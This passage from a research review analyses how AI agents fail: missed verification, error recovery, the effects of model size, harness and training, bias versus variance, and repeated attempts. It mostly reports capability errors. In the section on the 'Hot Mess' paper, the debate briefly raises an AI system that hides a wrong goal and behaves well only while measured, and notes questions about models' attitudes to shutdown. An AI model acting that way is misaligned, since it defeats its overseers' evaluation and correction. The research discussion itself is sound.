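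An uncorrected error makes the next step harder. Agents passed 70% of steps that came after a passed step but only 14% of steps that came after a failed one. Some of this gap exists because difficult projects have more failures of every kind. However, most of the tests also covered earlier features, so an agent often had to repair old errors before it could pass.

### Three models on IT tasks

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents diagnose faults in computer systems. The researchers labelled 310 runs using a list of 14 kinds of failure. Recall in the table measures how much of the correct diagnosis the agent found.

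| Model | Runs | Average recall | Kinds of failure per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash, the stronger model, had fewer things go wrong in each failed run than GPT-OSS-120B did. GPT-OSS-120B lost track of the earlier conversation in 24% of its runs, whereas Gemini 3 Flash never did. Gemini 3 Flash's main remaining problem was incorrect verification, which was 52% more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones. It often found the right signals but stopped before confirming them.

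Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure across all three models, but later in the article they list it among the errors from which agents can recover. The link with failure is also partly true by definition, because an agent that accepts a wrong diagnosis has failed to verify it. Repeating a step was mostly harmless. It occurred in more than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs, often because the agent had to query a system again to see whether a fix had worked. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which used the same list of failures, also found repetition common in both successful and failed runs by Gemini 3 Flash.

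Problems with checking also occur outside IT work and programming. In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues analysed about 10,000 runs by seven models on four benchmarks, including customer service and simulated household chores. They sorted the failures into three categories: mistakes in plans and actions, failures to monitor progress, and failures to judge the outcome. Some patterns recurred across benchmarks and model families. Two of the three categories concern checking, which supports treating it as a separate ability.

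### Why checking can lag behind doing

An agent that misunderstands a task will usually write a test based on the same misunderstanding. In one of Zeng and colleagues' projects, Qwen 3.8 Max was building an email server and swapped two parts of a command to match a test it had written, although the official specification in its folder gave the correct order. The test passed because the program and the test now contained the same mistake.

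Such shared mistakes limit what extra checking can achieve. Suppose 40% of an agent's errors come from misunderstandings that also affect its checks, and the agent repairs all the rest. Its error rate falls to 40% of the original, so its horizon grows to only 2.5 times its original length. Repeating the checks doesn't extend it further.

Agents also tend to test only the cases they thought of. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which covers 55,487 requests that ten models submitted as finished, concludes that agents test their own code rather than the user's request. After 20 successive requests on the same software, the code passed the final request's tests 84% to 94% of the time. But in 29% to 55% of those passing runs, something from an earlier request or the original software no longer worked.

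In 75% of failed runs in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), the agent either didn't test what the user would do or tested a convenient substitute. For example, an internal function could pass its test while the live service kept using the old one. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in engineering simulations. One agent's program passed the agent's own tests but failed on a distorted grid they didn't include. In 6% of the 249 failures in that study, the agent changed its program after testing and submitted it without checking it again.

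An agent's own passing test can be very weak evidence that its code works. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents on features that changed in stages. Among runs at the same stage of the same task, 52.9% passed the hidden tests when the agent's own last test had passed, compared with 47.9% when it had failed. Agents also failed to notice earlier errors in 95% of the stages that followed a failure.

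Many environments give no signal that anything is wrong. Hu and colleagues found that errors in desktop tasks typically went unnoticed for 17 steps, and 60% became visible only at the end. In Rahman and colleagues' study, software agents, which had tests to run, recovered much more often than terminal agents. But a signal helps only if the agent uses it. Robots often carry on with an empty gripper even though their cameras show the missed grasp.

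Language-model agents overlook evidence too. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed multi-agent runs. In 72% of them, a message or observation contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. One agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. These percentages exaggerate how often agents ignore evidence, because the sample excluded successful runs, and most of the runs in which an agent noticed the contradiction and fixed the error would have succeeded.

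Comparing the work with an independent reference can expose errors that an agent's own tests miss because they share its misunderstanding of the task. In one of Zeng and colleagues' projects, agents had to build software for encrypted connections. In a successful run, Claude Opus 5.5 found and installed an established set of tests for such software, then fixed the errors they revealed. In a failed run, Gemini 4 Argon tested its work only against one existing program. The same models can therefore check their work effectively when they look for evidence that doesn't depend on their own reading of the task.

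### Training agents to check and recover

Several experiments show that training improves checking, so the lag is not due to an inherent inability of language models. Hu and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 on examples in which an agent traces an error back to its source and repairs it. Awareness of errors rose by 12 percentage points and recovery by 10, from almost zero. Training the same model only on successful runs raised ordinary task success from 9.2% to 13.8% but did not improve recovery, so recovery is at least partly a separate skill.

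Luo and colleagues had a smaller model attempt each task until it had a complete solution. A stronger model then took over, checked the solution and repaired any errors. They trained the smaller model only on the stronger model's part. Its success rate on TerminalBench 2.1 rose by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on its size. This was 4 to 9 points more than it gained from training on the stronger model's complete runs. Slightly more than half of the gain came from better work after the first solution, and the rest came from better first solutions.

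Training the smaller model on its own mistakes also did less harm to its performance on other tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which the training didn't cover, copying complete runs lowered success by 6 to 26 points, while training on checks and repairs changed it by −2 to +4 points.

Xie and colleagues went further with ReTerm, in which an agent practises recovering from its own failures. They saved the state of the computer after failed runs by Qwen3.5-9B, had a stronger model repair them, and used 6,000 of these repairs as training examples. In a second phase, which used reinforcement learning, the agent made 16 attempts to recover from each saved failure and learned from the ones that succeeded. New failures replaced old ones, so the agent always practised on its recent mistakes.

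| Training | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Examples of recovery only | 25.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 28.0% |
| Examples and practice at recovery (ReTerm) | 34.8% |

ReTerm also raised success by 7 to 12 points in three harnesses it hadn't trained with, so the gains were not specific to one set-up. An AI judge assessed how often the agents recovered from errors in planning, tool use, implementation, verification and managing time or other resources, and people reviewed its verdicts. In every category, ReTerm recovered more often than the original model and the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but it recovered from at most 32% of errors in any category except tool use.

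Tool errors are probably the exception because they usually come with an error message. For other errors, a separate checker can supply some of the missing signal, as Rahman and colleagues' small verifier, Scout, did when it chose among finished attempts. But the agent still needs access to the evidence. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, even the trained model could not reliably recover once the error was 20 or more steps old and its screenshot was leaving the agent's context.

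## What model size, tools, training and repeated attempts each remove

Training agents to recover from errors helped them even when their model size and harness stayed the same. Developers can also use a larger model, give it better tools, or let it attempt a task several times and keep the best result. These four methods remove different errors, but most comparisons are between agents that differ in more than one of them.

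### What a fair test holds fixed

A test of size needs models with the same design and training, running in the same harness under the same limits. Models from one family come close to this, although developers may still train the larger ones differently. The limits matter because a better model may need more context. In the harness study described below, three models of increasing size solved 9.4%, 11.4% and 6.4% of the same software tasks when a run ended once its history filled a small context window. When the harness summarised old history instead, they solved 23.8%, 39.6% and 58.4%, showing a benefit of size that the first setup had hidden.

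A test of tools keeps the model and tasks fixed but changes one part of the harness. A test of training compares versions of one model that differ only in their training. This comparison should cover several model sizes, because the effects of size and training can depend on each other, as they did for the Qwen3 models in *CLI-Universe*.

Researchers testing repeated attempts should keep the whole agent fixed and report how they choose among the results. They should also include a single attempt with the same total budget, since the agent might have used the extra computation just as well in one long run.

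### One harness, four models

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested model size and tools in a harness they built. They used Nemotron-3 models with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral-Medium-3.5, which has 128 billion. The agents worked on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. For each model and benchmark, they combined five ways of handling a long history with four sizes of context window, then added one setting without a written plan and one without predefined tools. This gave 22 settings for each of the eight pairs of model and benchmark, or 176 in total.

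GPT-5.5 classified each failed SWE-bench run by the first stage that went wrong: finding the right file, finding the right lines, writing the repair, or verifying it. The published figures are shares of failed runs. The table adds conditional rates calculated from those shares, for runs with a written plan, all the tools and a context window of 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Tasks solved | Failures at finding the file (share) | Failures at finding the file (conditional rate) | Failures at the repair (share) | Failures at the repair (count) | Failures at the repair (conditional rate) |
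|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 56.3% | 42% | 32.4% | 121 | 47% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 44.3% | 25% | 44.6% | 125 | 36% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 16.4% | 6% | 64.9% | 111 | 25% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 16.0% | 5% | 60.3% | 95 | 21% |

The smallest model mostly failed to find the right file, while the largest usually found it and then wrote a bad repair. Bad repairs doubled as a share of failures, but their number hardly changed, because the largest model reached the repair stage in about 452 tasks and the smallest in only 256. Once it had the right file and lines, the largest model failed about half as often as the smallest. It improved much more at finding the file, by 87%. The extra tasks in which it reached the repair stage were probably harder, so it may have improved at writing repairs by more than half.

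These stages only roughly match perception, planning and execution. The smallest model ended 28% of its runs without editing anything, which could account for up to two thirds of its failures to find the file. In some of those runs, the agent may have given up rather than misread the code. Repair involves choosing a change and coding it, so the results don't show which of the two improved less.

Verification accounted for at most 7.1% of failures in these four cases, far below the 47% to 60% that *CLI-Universe* reported for leading models. The two studies classify failures differently. When the agent's own tests miss a bad repair, Fan and colleagues count it as a failed repair, because the repair went wrong first.

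#### A written plan

When planning was on, the model had to write a plan and keep it updated, and the harness added the current plan to every prompt. The model could still plan in its ordinary reasoning when planning was off.

The plan raised the smallest model's success on SWE-bench from 13.6% to 25.2%. Without the plan, half of the model's runs ended within five turns, and failures to find the right file rose from about 210 to 319. The plan apparently helped by keeping the agent working, since there is no direct evidence that it helped the agent choose better steps.

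For Nemotron-3 550B and Mistral, the plan cut the cost per SWE-bench task by about 30%, mostly because the agents ran fewer tests after their edits. Their success rates were 2.0 and 0.4 percentage points lower with the plan. Nemotron-3 120B also did slightly worse with the plan, and its cost rose. None of the three declines in success rate was statistically significant.

#### Predefined tools

In the standard setting, agents had separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, as well as bash, a command line that can do all three. In another setting, they had to use only bash for these tasks.

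| Model | SWE-bench, all tools | SWE-bench, bash only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, bash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The smallest model kept calling tools that no longer existed, and 66% of its bash-only runs on Terminal-Bench ended with such calls. The largest model combined several operations in one command, which roughly halved its cost on SWE-bench and slightly raised its success rate.

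A change of tools can look like a change in perception. When Mistral ran on SWE-bench without the predefined tools, the share of its failed runs caused by not finding the file rose from 16.0% to 41.4%. Failed runs also became more common, so the number of these failures rose from about 25 to 113. This increase accounts for three quarters of the additional failures, and most of the rest were failed repairs.

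But Mistral ended 164 of its bash-only runs without editing a file, so it must have found the right file in about 50 of those. It also had no general difficulty with bash, since on Terminal-Bench it already used bash for 72% of its work and, if anything, did better without the other tools. It probably had trouble searching and editing a large code base through the command line, which is closer to an execution problem than a misreading. Switching to bash alone also removed some automatic checks that the harness ran after each edit, so it tested a whole interface rather than the number of tools alone.

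#### Room for the history

Any method of shortening the history helped a great deal in the smallest context window, 32,000 tokens. Averaged over the four models, these methods raised success on SWE-bench by 35.7 percentage points there, compared with 2.7 points in the largest window. Without them, 79% of runs overflowed the smallest window and 9% overflowed the largest.

The methods let runs continue but hardly changed where they failed. At 128,000 tokens, the mix of failures was similar whichever method the harness used. Two methods let models retrieve material that the harness had removed, but the models rarely did so, and the option did not improve success.

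Fan and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The size of these chance differences depends on how often an agent's result changes when it repeats the same task.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Statisticians call the part of an error that repeats on every attempt bias, such as when an agent always reads dates in the American order. They call the part that varies between attempts variance, such as when an agent sometimes skips a row.

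Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured both parts by asking models the same questions many times. For coding tasks, they looked at each test that a program should pass. If the agent's code passes a test in a fraction p of its runs, the error splits as follows:

error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

Bias and variance add up to the error. If the code passes in 80% of runs, the error is 20%, of which 4 percentage points are bias and 16 are variance. If it passes in 20% of runs, the error is 80%, with 64 points of bias and the same 16 points of variance. If it never passes, the error is 100%, all of it bias.

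The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. For a single test, this equals the agent's pass rate, p, so a high value can mean that the agent usually succeeds. Across many tests, it is an average of the pass rates that gives more weight to tests the agent often fails.

#### How the two parts change

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench) and questions about a model's attitude to things like being shut down.

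Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain this, because models reason longer on hard questions. The researchers also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. Variance was still a larger share of the error among the longer answers, even though they were about as accurate.

Size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. As size increased, variance made up a smaller share of the remaining error on easy MMLU questions but a larger share on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate test, the researchers trained small networks of up to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curve. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew.

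Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the share of error due to variance for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it much more. With up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed the same.

#### Objections to the study

Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that the experiments don't support this. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a model that almost never errs counts as highly incoherent if its few errors vary. A rock, which does the same thing every time, would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also considers the results on size mixed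 at best. In the Gemma3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions.

One of the paper's authors replied that "coherence" had been a confusing name for consistency across repeated answers, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for AI safety. RobertM also objected that the paper ignores AI systems that hide a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein, another author, answered that such a system would consistently produce the wrong outcome and so count as biased. RobertM replied that it might behave well while anyone was measuring it.

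*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short answers to the same question. A short argument may support only one or two possible answers, while a long one can support any of them. The variation would then come from the question and be weak evidence about the model. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that varying errors have several causes, each with its own remedy.

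Longer reasoning was linked to more variable errors across many tasks and models, but the cause is uncertain. There is only weak evidence that variance makes up a larger share of error on hard tasks as models grow. Neither result shows that larger models vary more in absolute terms, because their total error fell.

### When another attempt helps

Repeated attempts help only if the agent sometimes succeeds at the task and something identifies the successful attempt. The table shows the expected success rate after five independent attempts. The imperfect check accepts 90% of correct results and 40% of wrong ones, and the user takes one of the accepted results at random. Luo and colleagues found that terminal agents missed errors at a rate similar to this 40% when they checked their own first solutions.

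| Agent | One attempt, or a random choice among five | Five attempts, imperfect check | Five attempts, perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 69% | 97% |
| Always solves half the tasks, never the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task one time in ten | 10% | 19% | 41% |

The first two agents have the same average, but another attempt helps only the first. With the imperfect check, extra attempts soon stop helping. The first agent can't exceed 69% however often it tries, because wrong results also pass the check.

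Voting doesn't require a way to check answers, but it can reduce accuracy. On a question with two possible answers, a majority vote among five attempts raises accuracy to 84% for an agent that is right 70% of the time, but lowers it to 16% for one that is right 30% of the time.

*SkillTV-Bench* (2026) found that extra attempts can fail to help when a poor judge chooses among them. A single run succeeded 22.9% of the time on its 14 tasks. Choosing among ten runs with GPT-5.2 did slightly worse, and majority voting was most accurate with five runs and declined with more. A good selector helps. Rahman and colleagues' verifier, Scout, improved results on terminal tasks, but on SWE-bench Verified it reached only 78.0%, compared with 75.6% for a single run by Claude Opus 4.6.

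The share of tasks that an agent solves at least once is therefore an upper limit on what repeated attempts can achieve. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports this limit separately from the result of a selector without access to the right answer. The selector uses clues such as the number of steps in a run and how much the code from different attempts overlaps.

### Running the same desktop task again

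Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so it solved about 42% sometimes and 22% never. In the researchers' other tests, this agent's average success rate was 57.6%. If its average was the same here, about half of its failed runs were on tasks it never solved, and more attempts of the same kind would not have helped with those tasks.

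The researchers then compared ways to raise the success rate. They rewrote the instructions to state exactly what the scoring program required, or let the agent retry up to five times after failing. Some agents learned only that they had failed, while others got an explanation from a simulated user.

| Set-up | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 57.6% | 70.2% | 50.8% |
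| Clearer instructions, no retries | 68.1% | 73.1% | 55.5% |
| Retries without an explanation | 64.5% | 73.2% | 62.3% |
| Retries with an explanation | 73.0% | 77.4% | 72.7% |

Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 more than retries did, so some of its failures came from ambiguous instructions. An explanation can correct a misreading that a blind retry can repeat, which would explain why explanations raised success by a further 4 to 10 points. The scoring program also provided a perfect check on whether the agent needed another attempt, and a user who has to judge the result without such a program would gain less from retries.

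Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tried to remove the variation itself by making three smaller models always choose the most likely next token instead of sampling. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Less randomness makes an agent repeat its failures as well as its successes. Some variation also remains because the computer can behave differently between runs. Purely cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs from 61.2% to 55.7%.

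Reusing lessons from earlier runs had mixed results. A model compared successful and failed runs of a task and wrote a plan for the next runs. After two rounds, GPT-5's average success rate rose from 68.1% to 72.5%, while the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi 2.5 changed by less than one percentage point.

### Whether newer agents are more consistent

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks were 165 research questions from GAIA and 26 customer-service cases from τ-bench. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is:

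consistency = (2p − 1)²

Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1.

Rabanser and colleagues report that overall reliability improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose sharply. Overall reliability includes how well agents cope with reworded instructions and how accurately they judge their own chances of success. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to attempt a task.

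However, an agent can also score well on consistency by failing every time. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time and has a consistency of 0.80. The ten agents with accuracies between 27% and 72% have consistencies of 0.55 to 0.73, and the four most accurate agents have consistencies of 0.81 to 0.87. An agent that improves from very poor to average may therefore become less consistent simply because it no longer fails every time.

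The same figures can be used to split error roughly into bias and variance. For a task with two outcomes, variance is (1 − consistency) / 4. The most accurate agent fails 20% of the time and has a consistency of 0.85, so its variance is 3.75%, or about 19% of its total error. Variance makes up 15% to 23% of total error for the other three leading agents and 6% for the least accurate agent. These estimates slightly understate the variance because they use only five runs per task.

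Most of the error is therefore bias, even in the best agents on these two benchmarks. Retries could still remove more than the variance, because an agent that solves a task half the time has equal bias and variance on it and would benefit from another attempt. But some errors occur on every attempt, and removing those requires a better model, better tools, different training or clearer instructions.

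### The stages and the four methods

The table combines these findings with the evidence on each stage. "Strong" means controlled comparisons show a large effect or several studies agree. "Moderate" means the evidence is narrower, and "weak" means something else could easily explain the result. An empty cell means that none of the studies described here tested that combination, so the method might still work.

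| Stage | Larger model | Better tools or harness | More or better training | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Fewer errors in finding relevant code; moderate | Fewer errors when the harness supplies text, positions or suitable search tools; strong | Fewer misread game boards; moderate | |
| Prediction | Fewer errors about road users; moderate. Fewer about an agent's own actions; weak | Little or no gain from simulators and forecasts; moderate | Fewer errors about road users, but data and model size grew together; weak | |
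| Planning | Fewer bad repairs, which include coding errors; weak | A written plan helps a weak model finish but adds little for strong ones; moderate | Fewer errors on puzzles after training to reason; strong | Mixed results from reusing plans; weak |
| Execution in software | Fewer failed calls and longer error-free runs; strong | Fewer failed calls, especially in weak models; strong | Fewer tool errors, and less self-conditioning after training to reason; moderate | Small gain from voting; weak |
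| Execution in robots | More benefit from extra data; weak | Finer precision with a wrist camera; moderate | Fewer failures after practice on the same task; strong | |
| Checking and recovery | More repairs, but no clear gain in detection; moderate | More repairs when the agent gets useful feedback; moderate | More repairs after practice at recovery; strong | More successes with a good selector, none with a poor one; moderate |
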